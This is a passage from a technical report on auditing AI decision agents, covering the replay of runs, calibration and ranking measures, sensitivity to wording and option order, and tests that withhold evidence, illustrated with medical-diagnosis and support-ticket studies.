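The zero is not very surprising, because the old numbers were still in the agent's message history, its program variables and the files it had derived from them. No prompt mentioned a fault, so the agent had little reason to read the file again. But anyone who corrects a result halfway through a run and lets the agent continue creates the same situation. The claim-checking agents behaved similarly when the researchers resumed 24 saved runs partway through. When the researchers corrected only the tool's scores,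 citations still differed from the healthy run in 7 of the 24. When they also corrected the history, citations differed in 2, the same as the repeat baseline.

Replaying a text-writing agent that runs code requires checkpoints of its variables and files as well as a log of messages. Decision agents are simpler to replay because the decision model rereads the current file for every question. Correcting a result in Decision2Care's file corrects it for all later questions, although the agent may already have chosen some tests because of the wrong value.

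### Decisions that the recorded path does not settle

Even a perfect record may not determine the decision. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested this on AgentClinic, a simulation in which an AI agent plays a doctor who interviews a patient, orders tests and makes a final diagnosis. They took completed runs, removed the diagnosis and had the same model write it again ten times from the same interview and test results. Each model had 20 cases with 10 runs each, which gave 2,000 new diagnoses.

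| Model | All ten right or all ten wrong | More than 20% but less than 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% of runs | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

In about a third of GPT-5-mini's runs, the same interview led to a correct diagnosis on some draws and an incorrect one on others. A reviewer looking for the finding that caused an error in such a run may well find a convincing one, but the same finding was present when the model got the diagnosis right. The faithful explanation is that the evidence didn't determine the model's diagnosis, so the result depended on chance.

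These figures probably understate the role of chance in two ways. A model that is right 90% of the time from a given interview will be right all ten times in 35% of such tests, and the table counts it as consistent. The test also grades each answer only as right or wrong, so ten different wrong diagnoses count as agreement. But Gill and colleagues used only cases that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, where chance should matter more than usual. GPT-5.6-Terra's result suggests that the problem is mainly with weaker models.

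Some of the variation that looks like chance may come from reasoning that the log does not record. Of the three weaker models, only Qwen3-Next exposes the reasoning it writes before answering. A reviewer of the other two cannot tell whether a different diagnosis followed from a different chain of thought.

A decision agent avoids this last draw because its controller applies a fixed rule to the probabilities. The probabilities themselves still vary slightly, which could matter wherever the record shows an option close to a threshold or to its nearest rival. For either kind of agent, rerunning the decision a few times from the saved state takes little compute, and this test should come before any search for the decisive piece of evidence.

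### When the hosted model changes

Like many commercial models, Jev runs only on the servers of its developer, TypeSafe AI. If the developer withdraws a version, nobody can replay the decisions it made. Answers can also change while the version name stays the same, because the hardware and its numerical settings affect the output too.

Yi and colleagues give an example from a simpler computation. They searched the same data for the ten nearest neighbors of each of 2,638 blood cells, using two types of chip that were both working properly. The chips returned different sets of neighbors for 174 cells. Turning off one low-precision rounding step removed all 174 disagreements. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see such settings, let alone record them.

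But they can keep a fixed set of old requests with the original answers and resend the requests before each audit. If the new answers differ from the originals by more than the repeat baseline, the model is no longer the one that made the decision, and experiments on it explain only its current behavior. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computer can avoid most of this problem by saving the weights and settings.

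### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law requires logs and explanations, but not replay. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor their operation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most Annex III uses when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects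 on the person, and Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that it applies even if a human made the final decision. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists no exception for this article, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical reach is uncertain because the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Neither article requires a company to show that its explanation is faithful.

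## Checking what the recorded probabilities mean

A replay can confirm that the decision model returns 0.81 for the backpack refund, but not that 0.81 is a good estimate. The model must be calibrated for the shop's manager to take 0.81 to mean that answers like this one are right about 81 times in 100. To check the calibration, she needs many past complaints whose correct answers she knows. The result won't change the rule-level account, but it will show whether the shop was wise to let the agent act on such numbers.

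### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by the probability of the top answer, then averages the gaps between stated probability and actual success:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin, *N* the number in all bins, *a* the share of the bin's answers that were right, and *c* their mean stated probability. An invented model with 100 answers might look like this:

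| Mean stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | | ECE = 0.075 |

The model is under-confident in the lowest bin and over-confident in the other two. These gaps partly cancel in the overall averages, 0.835 for stated confidence and 0.80 for accuracy, so comparing only the averages would miss more than half of the error. This form of ECE covers only the top answer, so a low value does not show that probabilities for other answers, such as the 0.05 that Decision2Care's model once gave to pulmonary embolism, are reliable. Evaluators also choose different bins, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

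Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some calibration error on a finite sample. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 25 answers, about 20 should be right, but by chance the number will often be 18 or 22. The average gap between 0.8 and the fraction of right answers, from chance alone, is about 0.06. With 500 answers it is about 0.014.

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) calculates this floor for each question. It keeps the model's stated probabilities and simulates the outcomes, so that an answer at 0.8 has an 80% chance of counting as right, then averages the ECE over 200 repetitions. For 500 items, the floor ranged from 0.002 on questions where the model was nearly certain to 0.049 where it spread its probability widely. An ECE of 0.04 would therefore suggest miscalibration on the first kind of question but not on the second. The paper divides the ECE by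 the floor, and notes that a calibrated model can reach a ratio of about 1.5 by chance.

### Ranking

A badly calibrated model can still give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. The standard measure of this ability is the area under the ROC curve, called the ranking score below. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random ordering, and 1 is perfect.

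A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero but a ranking score of 0.5. A second model that is also right 80% of the time might give 0.60 to each right answer and 0.55 to each wrong one. Its ranking would be perfect, but its probabilities would be far too low. A hospital that wants to pass doubtful cases to a doctor needs good ranking, while a controller that weighs the harm from one kind of mistake against the harm from another needs calibration.

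Engineers often correct miscalibrated probabilities by temperature scaling. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to sum to 1, choosing the *T* that best fits a set of past cases. This never changes which answer is most probable. With *T* = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25.

### Why calibration does not reveal reasons

Suppose two models assess the same 100 patients for pulmonary embolism. Both give every patient a probability of 0.8, and 80 of the patients have an embolism. One model gets its 0.8 from the patients' breathing, pulse and blood tests. The other has learned that 80% of the files with a certain hospital's stamp belong to embolism patients, and all 100 files have that stamp.

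Both models are perfectly calibrated, and their logged probabilities are identical. If a clerk removes the stamp, the model that uses the findings still returns 0.8, but the model that uses the stamp has lost its only input. The stamp model will also fail once the hospital admits a different mix of patients. No calibration test on the original 100 files could have revealed these problems, because calibration measures how well the probabilities match outcomes, not which evidence the model used.

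Temperature scaling also shows that a model's calibration can improve without any change in its reasons. An engineer can make a badly calibrated model well calibrated by changing the temperature, *T*, and the model will still choose the same answers based on the same parts of the text.

### TypedBench and the missing line

TypedBench, released in October 2026, tests whether decision models apply a written rule. Seven programs generate the items, such as support tickets and suspicious emails, and compute the correct answers from the rule stated in the question. The items are new, so no model can have memorized them. But they are more uniform than real messages, and a small classifier trained on similar items got every answer right.

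The hardest question for most models is a ticket's priority. The priority starts at 0 if the customer only asks for information, 1 if they request something, or 2 if they cannot use the product or money is at stake. It goes up by 1 if the customer is angry and by 1 for a gold or enterprise account, to a maximum of 4. An angry enterprise customer who wants to change an email address gets a 3.

Sharma and colleagues put each question to Jev, two versions of a small open model called Laya, and three sizes of another called Kev. They also restated each question in several ways without changing its meaning. Jev's results were as follows:

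| Question | Median accuracy | Range across wordings | ECE divided by floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket priority | 87.4% | 70.8–94.6% | 2.2 |
| Is the email phishing? | 98.4% | 98.4–99.8% | 4.3 |
| Type of attack | 100% | 98.4–100% | 1.8 |
| Urgency of the email | 100% | 100% | 1.9 |

On all four questions, Jev's calibration error was well above what chance explains. Jev was under-confident, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. It still ranked its own errors well, matching or beating every other decision model on every question.

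Under-confidence can ruin a rule that uses the probabilities. If a missed attack is as bad as 20 false alarms, a controller should flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev's probabilities for legitimate mail were nearly all above that line. Although Jev's top answer was right for 98% of the emails, the rule flagged 498 of 500, about half of them legitimate.

The 24-point range in accuracy applies only to ticket priority. It is still a serious problem for anyone reading a log, because the log contains only one wording of the question, and another wording might have produced a different priority. Kev's three versions varied by 12 to 18 points on the same question, but they were much less accurate to begin with.

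In another test, the program deleted the account tier from each ticket, so that two neighboring priorities fitted equally well. A calibrated model should have divided its probability between them. Jev put an average of 0.89 on one priority, while the Kev models put 0.28 to 0.51 on the priority they rated most likely.

High confidence without the tier could be reasonable, since a strict reader of the rule might add nothing for a tier that the ticket does not mention and be sure of the lower priority. Kev's lower numbers may not be a response to the missing tier, because its versions got only 28% to 57% of priorities right even with the tier in place. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who finds 0.89 in a log still has to read the stored text to find out whether the file contained the information the decision needed.

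### Calibration on other tasks

Calibration on one task is a poor guide to calibration on another. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested eight decision models, including Jev, on the same requests. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.033 on office workflows and 0.032 on sorting requests among 150 possible intentions. On four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether an online discussion would turn into personal attacks, it was 0.251. Ranking answers by probability also failed to isolate reliable ones on those four tasks. Every decision model got at least a fifth wrong even among the tenth of its answers with the highest probabilities.

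The "correct" answers in the workflow benchmark came from another AI model, so a low ECE there means that Jev's probabilities were close to how often it agreed with that model.

Temperature scaling reduced Jev's error on the social-science tasks from 0.251 to 0.038, but a value of *T* that suits one kind of question can worsen calibration on another. Kev-9B's developer fitted its built-in temperature on questions with few options, and using that temperature on the 150 intentions raised the model's ECE from 0.051 to 0.377.

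Ordinary classifiers trained on a task's own labeled examples often did better. One such classifier reached 79.3% on the workflows, compared with 73.2% for Jev, and 95.3% on the intentions, compared with 91.3%. On two other benchmarks, its ECE was 0.022 for banking queries, compared with 0.073 for Jev, and 0.110 for emotions in Reddit comments, compared with 0.203. An organization with enough labeled cases may therefore get better probabilities from a trained classifier, but it would have to train one for each new question.

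There is little evidence on calibration in medicine. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven open decision models on 300 artificial emergency notes, 100 at each of three levels of urgency. Models with at least 4 billion parameters chose the right level for 97% to 100% of the notes. Their ECE was 0.073 to 0.108, again from under-confidence, and scaling reduced it to 0.015 or less. These results are good, but a program assembled the notes from stock phrases, and real patient files are messier.

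A model can have a low ECE and still make serious mistakes, as a yes/no version of the task shows. When Delaunay asked whether each patient required immediate care, Laya had the lowest ECE of the models he reports on, 0.025. It achieved this by answering no for 85% of patients, and it missed two thirds of the life-threatening emergencies.

### How the question changes the number

The larger models had a different problem with that question. They answered yes for every life-threatening case, but also for 72% to 100% of the patients in the middle group, who were urgent but stable. The answer key counted only the life-threatening cases as "immediate". When Delaunay then asked whether the patient needed life-saving resuscitation rather than urgent or non-urgent care, the larger models stopped answering yes for the middle group. For one of them, Tev1-4B, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 88.7% and ECE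 fell from 0.269 to 0.070.

The original error came partly from different interpretations of the word "immediate". A recorded probability applies to a statement as the model interprets it, which may differ from what the developer meant. The new wording also had a drawback that neither figure shows. Tev1-4B still made about 34 errors. If it still answered no for the non-urgent patients, all 34 were life-threatening cases that it now missed, which are the worse mistakes in an emergency department.

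Reversing a question can also lower accuracy. In TypedBench, Jev's accuracy fell 23 points when Sharma and colleagues replaced the question about phishing with "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

The probability a model gives a diagnosis depends on which other options are listed. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to cholecystitis, 0.5 to gallstones without cholecystitis and 0.2 to everything else. If the gallstones option is missing from the list and the other two keep their proportions, cholecystitis rises to 0.6 with no new evidence about the patient. Splitting an option into several lowers the probability of each. A disease with several diagnosis codes may therefore have each code rank below a less likely disease that has only one. Bao and colleagues added the extra choice between close codes at the end of Decision2Care's work-up for this reason.

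A model's output may also fail to show that the right option is missing. Sharma and colleagues removed the correct department from the options for 54 tickets. Jev's top probability averaged 0.89, compared with 0.99 when the correct department was available. When they added "none of the above", Jev chose it only 56% of the time, while Kev-9B chose it 98% of the time. Similarly, Rafe and Das found that Jev chose an explicit "out of scope" option for 58.5% of requests that fitted none of the 150 intentions.

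The names of options can override their descriptions. Rafe and Das gave the name "yes" to the description of the negative answer and "no" to the description of the positive one. On the workflow questions, 50.5% of Jev's answers switched to the other description, compared with 1.3% when they repeated a request unchanged. Sensible developers would not name options this way, so the test overstates the danger, but it shows that Jev relies heavily on the name. When the names were digits or random letters, at most 2.8% of answers changed. The four larger open models they tested were much less sensitive to the swap.

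The order of the options matters mainly for some small models. In Delaunay's tests, shuffling the options changed 9.8% of Tev1-0.8B's answers, 2.9% of Tev1-4B's and at most 1.3% of the other models'. For Decision2Care, Bao and colleagues tried 14 variants of wording, option order and record format, and overall accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. These small changes are reassuring about the agent's overall performance but less so about any single record, because some patients may gain a correct diagnosis while others lose one.

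### Questions asked together and the confidence field

Developers often send several questions in one request to save time. Decision2Care sends all its questions about a patient in about 14 requests. Delaunay used 900 inputs to compare answers to questions sent alone and in pairs. Pairing changed 15.2% of the choice answers from Nimble-9B, and 9.2% and 13.7% of the yes/no answers from two versions of Clef. It changed less than 1% of the answers from the other four models. Identical requests always returned identical results on his computer, so the pairing must have caused the changes.

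Adding an unrelated question, such as whether the text was in English, had almost no effect. The interference therefore comes from questions on related subjects, which an agent tends to ask together. Reversing the order of the two questions doesn't solve the problem, because it improved one model's yes/no answers and worsened another's.

Companion questions seem to have little effect on Jev's answers. In TypedBench, adding up to 20 of them changed at most 3% of any tested model's priority answers, which fits what Li and colleagues found for Jev. But if a hospital replaced Jev with Nimble, a companion question added only for the record could change the decision itself.

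Delaunay also worked out how Ollama, a program for running open models locally, computes the "confidence" figure it returns with a choice. In the version he used for his main tests, the figure for all seven models was the rescaled top probability described earlier for Jev. An earlier version used a formula based on how evenly the probabilities were spread. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old version returns 0.632 and the new one 0.844. A reviewer comparing logs from before and after the update could mistake the change in formula for an increase in the model's confidence.

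Neither version of the confidence figure adds information to the listed probabilities, so a report that cites both a probability of 0.896 and a confidence of 0.844 is citing the same evidence twice. The figure can also mislead when a developer merges options. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 and the controller treats the last two options as one answer, that answer has a probability of 0.60, but the confidence is still 0.10 because the program calculated it before the options were merged.

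### Decision2Care's confidence score

Decision2Care's confidence score comes from a separate yes/no question. After each work-up, Bao and colleagues asked the model whether the diagnosis the agent proposed was the patient's principal diagnosis. They used the probability of "yes" to decide which cases a doctor should review.

They compared it with the score Zhang and colleagues developed for text-writing agents, which measures how similar the diagnoses from five runs are. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, agreement between runs had a ranking score of 0.860, well above the 0.747 for the likelihood the model assigned to its diagnosis while writing it. Agreement is not a probability, though. Among cases with agreement of at least 0.90, 98.9% of the diagnoses were right.

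Decision2Care's single quick question did about as well at ranking as agreement over five runs of MIRA-v2, which requires four extra work-ups. The question had a ranking score of 0.831, while agreement scored 0.827, 0.830 and 0.870 with MIRA-v2's three language models. The study found no statistically significant difference between any of these scores and 0.831.

Bao and colleagues set a score threshold of 0.70 so that about half of the cases would pass without review. Of the 269 that passed, 265 had the right diagnosis. The other 277 went to review, including 67 of the agent's 71 errors and 210 correct diagnoses. This sorting is useful, but nearly half of the cases that passed were appendicitis, which the agent almost never gets wrong. Without appendicitis, 139 of 398 cases passed, and 135 of those were right. Some of the score's ranking ability may come from telling easy diseases from hard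 ones rather than from spotting doubtful cases within one disease.

Getting 265 of the 269 diagnoses above the threshold right doesn't establish that the confidence scores are calibrated. They would be well calibrated if most were near 0.98, but far too low if most were near 0.75, and the share of right answers would be the same either way. Bao and colleagues have tested only the ranking, and they say that a hospital would still have to assess calibration and validate the threshold on its own patients. They also have evidence that the threshold does not carry over to every situation. When they replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, few cases passed, and only 84.3% of those were right.

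Calibration is hard to test on such records because rare diseases provide too few cases and labels can be wrong. With 15 embolism patients and a stated probability of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08 between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whom their agent consistently diagnosed with epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, in line with the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for this condition, so the record listed diverticulitis and the agent's diagnosis counted as an error. A model that stated 99% confidence and was right 99% of the time would look over-confident when scored against such records.

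Many of Decision2Care's other probabilities cannot be calibrated in the ordinary sense. One of its questions is whether a particular laboratory test "should be ordered now", and hospital records contain no right answer to that. A researcher could compare the probabilities with what doctors ordered or what guidelines advise, but this would only measure agreement with a policy for ordering tests. The 0.5 threshold for ordering a blood test is best read as a setting of the agent.

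### Checks to run

After measuring the repeat baseline, an organization can run the checks below on a few hundred past cases. It should set the failure criteria in advance. The limit of 1.5 comes from Sharma and colleagues. The other limits are proposals that depend on what the controller does with the recorded probability.

| Check | How to run it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Compare probabilities with known outcomes, separately for each question | ECE is more than 1.5 times the finite-sample floor |
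| Ranking | Compute the ranking score within each disease or type of complaint | The 95% interval includes 0.5 |
| Review threshold | Choose the threshold on one set of cases and apply it to another | The upper limit for the error rate among accepted cases exceeds the rate the organization tolerates |
| Wording | Ask again in five paraphrases written beforehand | More actions change than between identical requests |
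| Option order and names | Shuffle the options, then give them neutral names | More actions change than between identical requests |
| Missing option | Remove the correct option | The top probability usually stays high enough to trigger an action |
| Missing evidence | Delete the line that decides the case | One answer usually keeps a probability high enough to trigger an action |
| Companion questions | Ask each question alone and with its usual companions | More actions change than between identical requests |
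| Confidence field | Recompute it from the stored probabilities | The documented formula does not reproduce it |

Passing the third check can mean accepting far fewer requests. Rafe and Das found that Jev could accept 93% of the requests covering 150 intentions at an error rate of about 5%. When they required 90% certainty that the error rate on new requests would stay at or below 5%, it could accept only 53%.

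Temperature scaling can often fix a failure on the first check, but not sensitivity to wording or option names, because it never changes which answer has the highest probability. To fix that sensitivity, the developer has to rewrite the question and repeat every check, since the new question will produce new probabilities.

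## Withholding or replacing evidence and deciding again

Erasing the hospital's stamp would expose the model that relied on it, which no calibration test could do. Any claim that a decision depended on particular evidence needs this kind of test. The reviewer reads the record, writes down which result she thinks mattered, removes or replaces it, and has the model decide again. She compares the change in the decision with how much it varies when the model is rerun on the same evidence, and with the effect of altering something she expects to be irrelevant.

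Reading more logs is no substitute for withholding or replacing evidence. Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026) argue in *Vision* that ordinary logs of agents' behavior lack the controlled variation needed to check an explanation. In the online shop, customers who report a ripped strap usually also ask for a refund, so a thousand logs may not show which of the two sentences raises the probability.

Software that highlights relevant passages is no substitute for withholding or replacing evidence either. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast method for finding evidence in the text that a decision model read. The paper distinguishes information that influenced the model from information relevant to the question, and its method looks for the latter. The method can find evidence for the correct answer even when the model answered wrongly. This helps someone correct the answer,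 but it doesn't explain the error.

### Re-scoring and re-running

A reviewer can let the model decide again in two ways. In re-scoring, she alters the finished file and asks only the final question again. In re-running, she lets the agent repeat the whole task, so an altered early result can change which tests it orders later.

Suppose an agent examines a man with pain in the upper abdomen. A blood test shows high lipase, an enzyme that leaks from an inflamed pancreas. The agent then orders a CT scan, the report describes a swollen pancreas, and the agent diagnoses pancreatitis. With invented numbers, the two tests of the lipase result might look like this:

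| | Results in the file | Probability of pancreatitis | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | High lipase; CT showing a swollen pancreas | 0.95 | Pancreatitis |
| Re-scoring without lipase | CT showing a swollen pancreas | 0.91 | Pancreatitis |
| Re-running without lipase | Ultrasound showing gallstones | 0.20 | Cholecystitis |

The agent ordered the CT because of the lipase result. When re-run without that result, it chose an ultrasound, found gallstones and stopped. Re-running measures what would have happened to this patient if the result had been missing from the start. Re-scoring suggests that the lipase hardly mattered, because it measures how much the final decision depended on a result given everything else the agent had collected, and the CT report is still in the file.

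Conversely, re-scoring may show a large effect and re-running none if the agent responds to the missing lipase result by ordering another test that reveals the pancreatitis.

Re-running the agent is the harder test to do well. Repeated runs differ more from one another even when the evidence is unchanged, and the tester has to stop the tools from returning the removed result again. With old hospital records, the agent may also ask for a scan that nobody performed, so the tools have no result to return.

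### Removing results from Decision2Care's files

Bao and colleagues re-scored the finished files from one run of all 546 admissions. They removed one source of evidence at a time and had the model code the diagnosis from the rest.

| Source removed | Cases with that source | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | −9.9 points |
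| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis patients only | 37 | −54.1 points |

Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points at most. In pancreatitis, removing any source other than the two enzymes made no difference.

The comparison with guidelines measured only the side query about diseases, so it didn't test whether the same evidence affected the final code. Removing evidence from the file does test this. On average, CT reports had raised the probability of the true disease most, ultrasound reports about half as much, and the physical examination hardly at all. Removing CT reports also reduced accuracy most, followed by ultrasound reports and then the physical examination. Across many patients, then, the differential is a fair guide to the evidence behind the final code.

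Removing the enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54.1 points among the 37 pancreatitis patients, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses, but by only 9.9 points among all 152 patients, a net loss of 15. Among the other 115 patients, the removal must therefore have corrected five more diagnoses than it spoiled. Some of the corrected cases may have been cholecystitis with raised enzymes, since the agent wrongly coded cholecystitis as gallstone pancreatitis 20 times over five runs.

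The small effect measured for the physical examination may understate its contribution. About 95% of work-ups began with the examination, and its findings may have led the agent to the right scan. Re-scoring cannot detect this contribution because it leaves the scan's report in the file.

### Repeating the whole work-up

Bao and colleagues also re-ran every case from the beginning, five times without the patient's history and five times with the decisive results replaced by normal ones. For imaging, the replacement was a normal report of the same type from a fixed template, and for blood tests such as lipase, it was a normal value.

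| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Share passing without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 86.5% | 0.650 | 49.7% |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 0.538 | 35.1% |
| Decisive results made normal | 22.2% | 0.379 | 4.2% |

Confidence fell along with accuracy, as it should if confidence depends on the evidence. Without the history, 97.5% of the diagnoses that passed were still right.

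The 27-point loss without the history may have come partly from the model lacking the history when it coded the diagnosis and partly from the agent ordering different tests. Re-scoring the original files without the history would show how much of the loss came from the final coding.

Accuracy in the last row is still measured against the recorded disease, even though the researchers have removed the signs of it, so an agent that follows the evidence should score badly. The agent would have coded 59.3% of cases correctly from the history alone, before any test. Adding normal results lowered this to 22.2%, which suggests that the model treats a normal result as evidence against a disease rather than ignoring it.

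The few cases that passed are worth examining for the same reason. In an average run, about 23 patients passed the confidence threshold, and about 19 of them received the original diagnosis even though the tests that should confirm it were normal. The rest of the file may have justified this, or the model may have relied on something it should not have. We can't tell which from the averages, but a reviewer could find out by removing more evidence from those files.

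### Treatment decisions

Bao and colleagues asked again whether each treatment was indicated, leaving out one kind of information at a time. They averaged the change in probability for each combination of treatment and omitted information. Of the 285 averages, 264 were within 0.05 of zero. The largest changes made medical sense. Without the electrolyte, kidney and glucose results, the probability of electrolyte replacement fell by 0.33 and that of glucose control by 0.23.

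The many small changes may understate how much the agent's treatments depend on the patient's results, because the researchers kept the diagnosis in the file throughout. The agent chose an appendectomy for all 147 patients it had correctly diagnosed with appendicitis, and once that diagnosis is in the file, the CT report adds little to the choice. But the agent may have made the diagnosis because of the report. To measure the report's full effect on treatment, the researchers would have to remove it before the diagnosis and let the agent continue from there.

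When these questions were repeated on unchanged files, the probability of a recommended treatment moved by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 recommendations (about one in 53) crossed the 0.50 threshold. If removing a result cancels one recommendation for one patient, the reviewer should therefore repeat the run both with and without the result before attributing the change to that result.

### The four confident errors

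At the 0.70 threshold, four wrong diagnoses passed without review. Bao and colleagues traced the agent's confidence through each work-up and found that, in all four cases, an imaging report raised it most, from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When they removed the imaging from the file and repeated the coding, three of the four diagnoses were correct.

The paper describes each error as traceable to a single report, but the experiment removed all imaging of that report's type. If a patient had two CT scans, both reports were removed. For three patients, the experiment shows that the wrong code depended on imaging of that type being in the file. It provides less evidence about why the imaging led to an error, and the explanation seems to differ from case to case.

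One of the three patients had a CT scan the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The report described bleeding after the operation, and the agent coded blood in the abdominal cavity. The hospital's record listed cholecystitis, the reason for the operation. The agent had read the report correctly, and removing this true and important finding led it to the diagnosis in the hospital's record. The original error has more to do with which diagnosis counts as principal than with how the agent used evidence.

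The other two patients had cholecystitis, which the agent coded as gallstones without cholecystitis in one case and as a blocked bile duct in the other. Without the imaging, it returned to cholecystitis. The imaging reports may have misled it, or cholecystitis may be the model's default guess for such patients, in which case removing almost any strong evidence would have produced the right answer. Removing a different source from the same files would help distinguish these two explanations.

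The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the agent never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. It coded cholecystitis after an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis". According to Bao and colleagues, the agent took this wording as the diagnosis. This is their most convincing explanation, but this was the only patient for whom removing the imaging did not lead to the correct diagnosis. Adding the lipase result from the hospital's record did not change the code either, though it lowered the confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a doctor.

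The explanation could still be true, because a file without enzymes may not contain enough to identify pancreatitis, whatever is in the ultrasound report. A more specific test would keep the report's description of the gallbladder and delete only the phrase about cholecystitis. If the code then changed, the phrase would be the cause.

None of this explains why the model gave one report so much weight. *AbductionBench* (2026) found that Jev did well at choosing explanations for short situations but did much worse than large language models when a long case contained many clues. On one set of diagnostic cases, Jev scored 50.7, compared with 74.7 for the large models. A model that is poor at combining clues might well follow a report that states a conclusion, but nobody has tested this on the four patients.

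### Evidence removal with controls

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a removal test with better controls, run by the developers of another family of decision models. These open models were released in October 2026. The test used two public question sets in which people had already marked the supporting text. The developers removed one supporting sentence in HoVer, which asks whether a claim is true, and one supporting paragraph in HotpotQA.

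Removing the evidence sentence lowered the probability of the supported answer in 90% to 97% of cases, with mean falls between 0.29 and 0.61. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an unrelated paragraph changed it by less than 0.015 on average, so the models were not reacting to just any edit. Other people had marked the evidence beforehand, so the developers could not choose which sentence to remove after seeing the models' answers.

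The developers have an interest in a good result, but they released the weights, so others can repeat the test. The more important limit is that both question sets require the reader to combine several facts, so removing one fact breaks the argument. But a patient's file often repeats information, so removing it from one place may have no effect.

### How removal tests mislead

Repeated information is the most common problem. Suppose a CT report and an ultrasound report both describe an inflamed gallbladder. Removing either one leaves the probability of cholecystitis at 0.95, and removing both lowers it to 0.30. A reviewer who removes one report at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Cheng and colleagues compared their method with removing one passage at a time. The two did about equally well where a single passage could change the answer, but removal did worse where the text contained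 the evidence twice.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, show how much can be missed by removing evidence one piece at a time. They gave five open language models 500 structured patient cases, hid different combinations of eight findings, and measured how the preferred diagnosis changed. Five medical reviewers then assessed 130 of the strongest effects and judged 11 to be invalid or shortcuts. In some of these, the absence of recent travel increased support for a diagnosis of asthma attack.

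Removing findings one at a time revealed none of the 11, and removing combinations of up to two revealed four. Combinations of up to three were certain to reveal all 11, because the researchers had drawn the 11 from those combinations, but the misses in the smaller searches are still informative. Testing every combination of up to three findings takes 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93 versions of each case, compared with nine for single findings. This is practical with a fast decision model but takes a lot of computation with a text-writing agent. The effect of a combination must then be divided among its findings, which is the purpose of methods such as Shapley values.

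The altered file may also be unlike anything the model would normally receive. Liao and colleagues point out that deleting "no chest pain" from a file makes the finding unknown rather than positive. Replacing results can create contradictions, such as a normal CT report for a patient with a rigid abdomen and a high fever. The model's confidence might then drop because of the contradiction rather than the loss of the original finding. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) deliberately creates strange evidence by replacing the treatment named in clinical trials with a nonsense word, a non-medical term or a toxic substance. A model's refusal to conclude that a poison works is weak evidence of how it uses ordinary trial results.

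An average can hide a large effect in the case a reviewer is examining. If removing a result lowers the probability of a treatment by 0.80 in five patients out of 100 and does nothing in the rest, the average change is 0.04. That average would count among Decision2Care's 264 small changes, although the result was decisive for five patients. Group averages can therefore show what a model tends to rely on, but explaining one patient's diagnosis requires a test on that patient's file.

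Evidence can affect a model's probabilities without changing its action. Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, from cases of that disease. One model still ranked the correct diagnosis first, but by a much smaller margin, while another ranked a different diagnosis first. The family history contributed to both models' confidence but decided the answer for only one, so a reviewer should state whether she is explaining the probability or the action.

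The last problem is that reviewers may choose what to remove after reading the record. Suppose removing an irrelevant result changes the diagnosis 5% of the time by chance. A reviewer who tries removing each of ten such results has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one that seems decisive. Bao and colleagues reduced this risk by following a fixed rule for the four errors, removing the imaging at which confidence rose most. But they had selected those cases because the diagnosis was wrong, which makes any change in it more likely to look like a correction.

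### Fixing the expected change in advance

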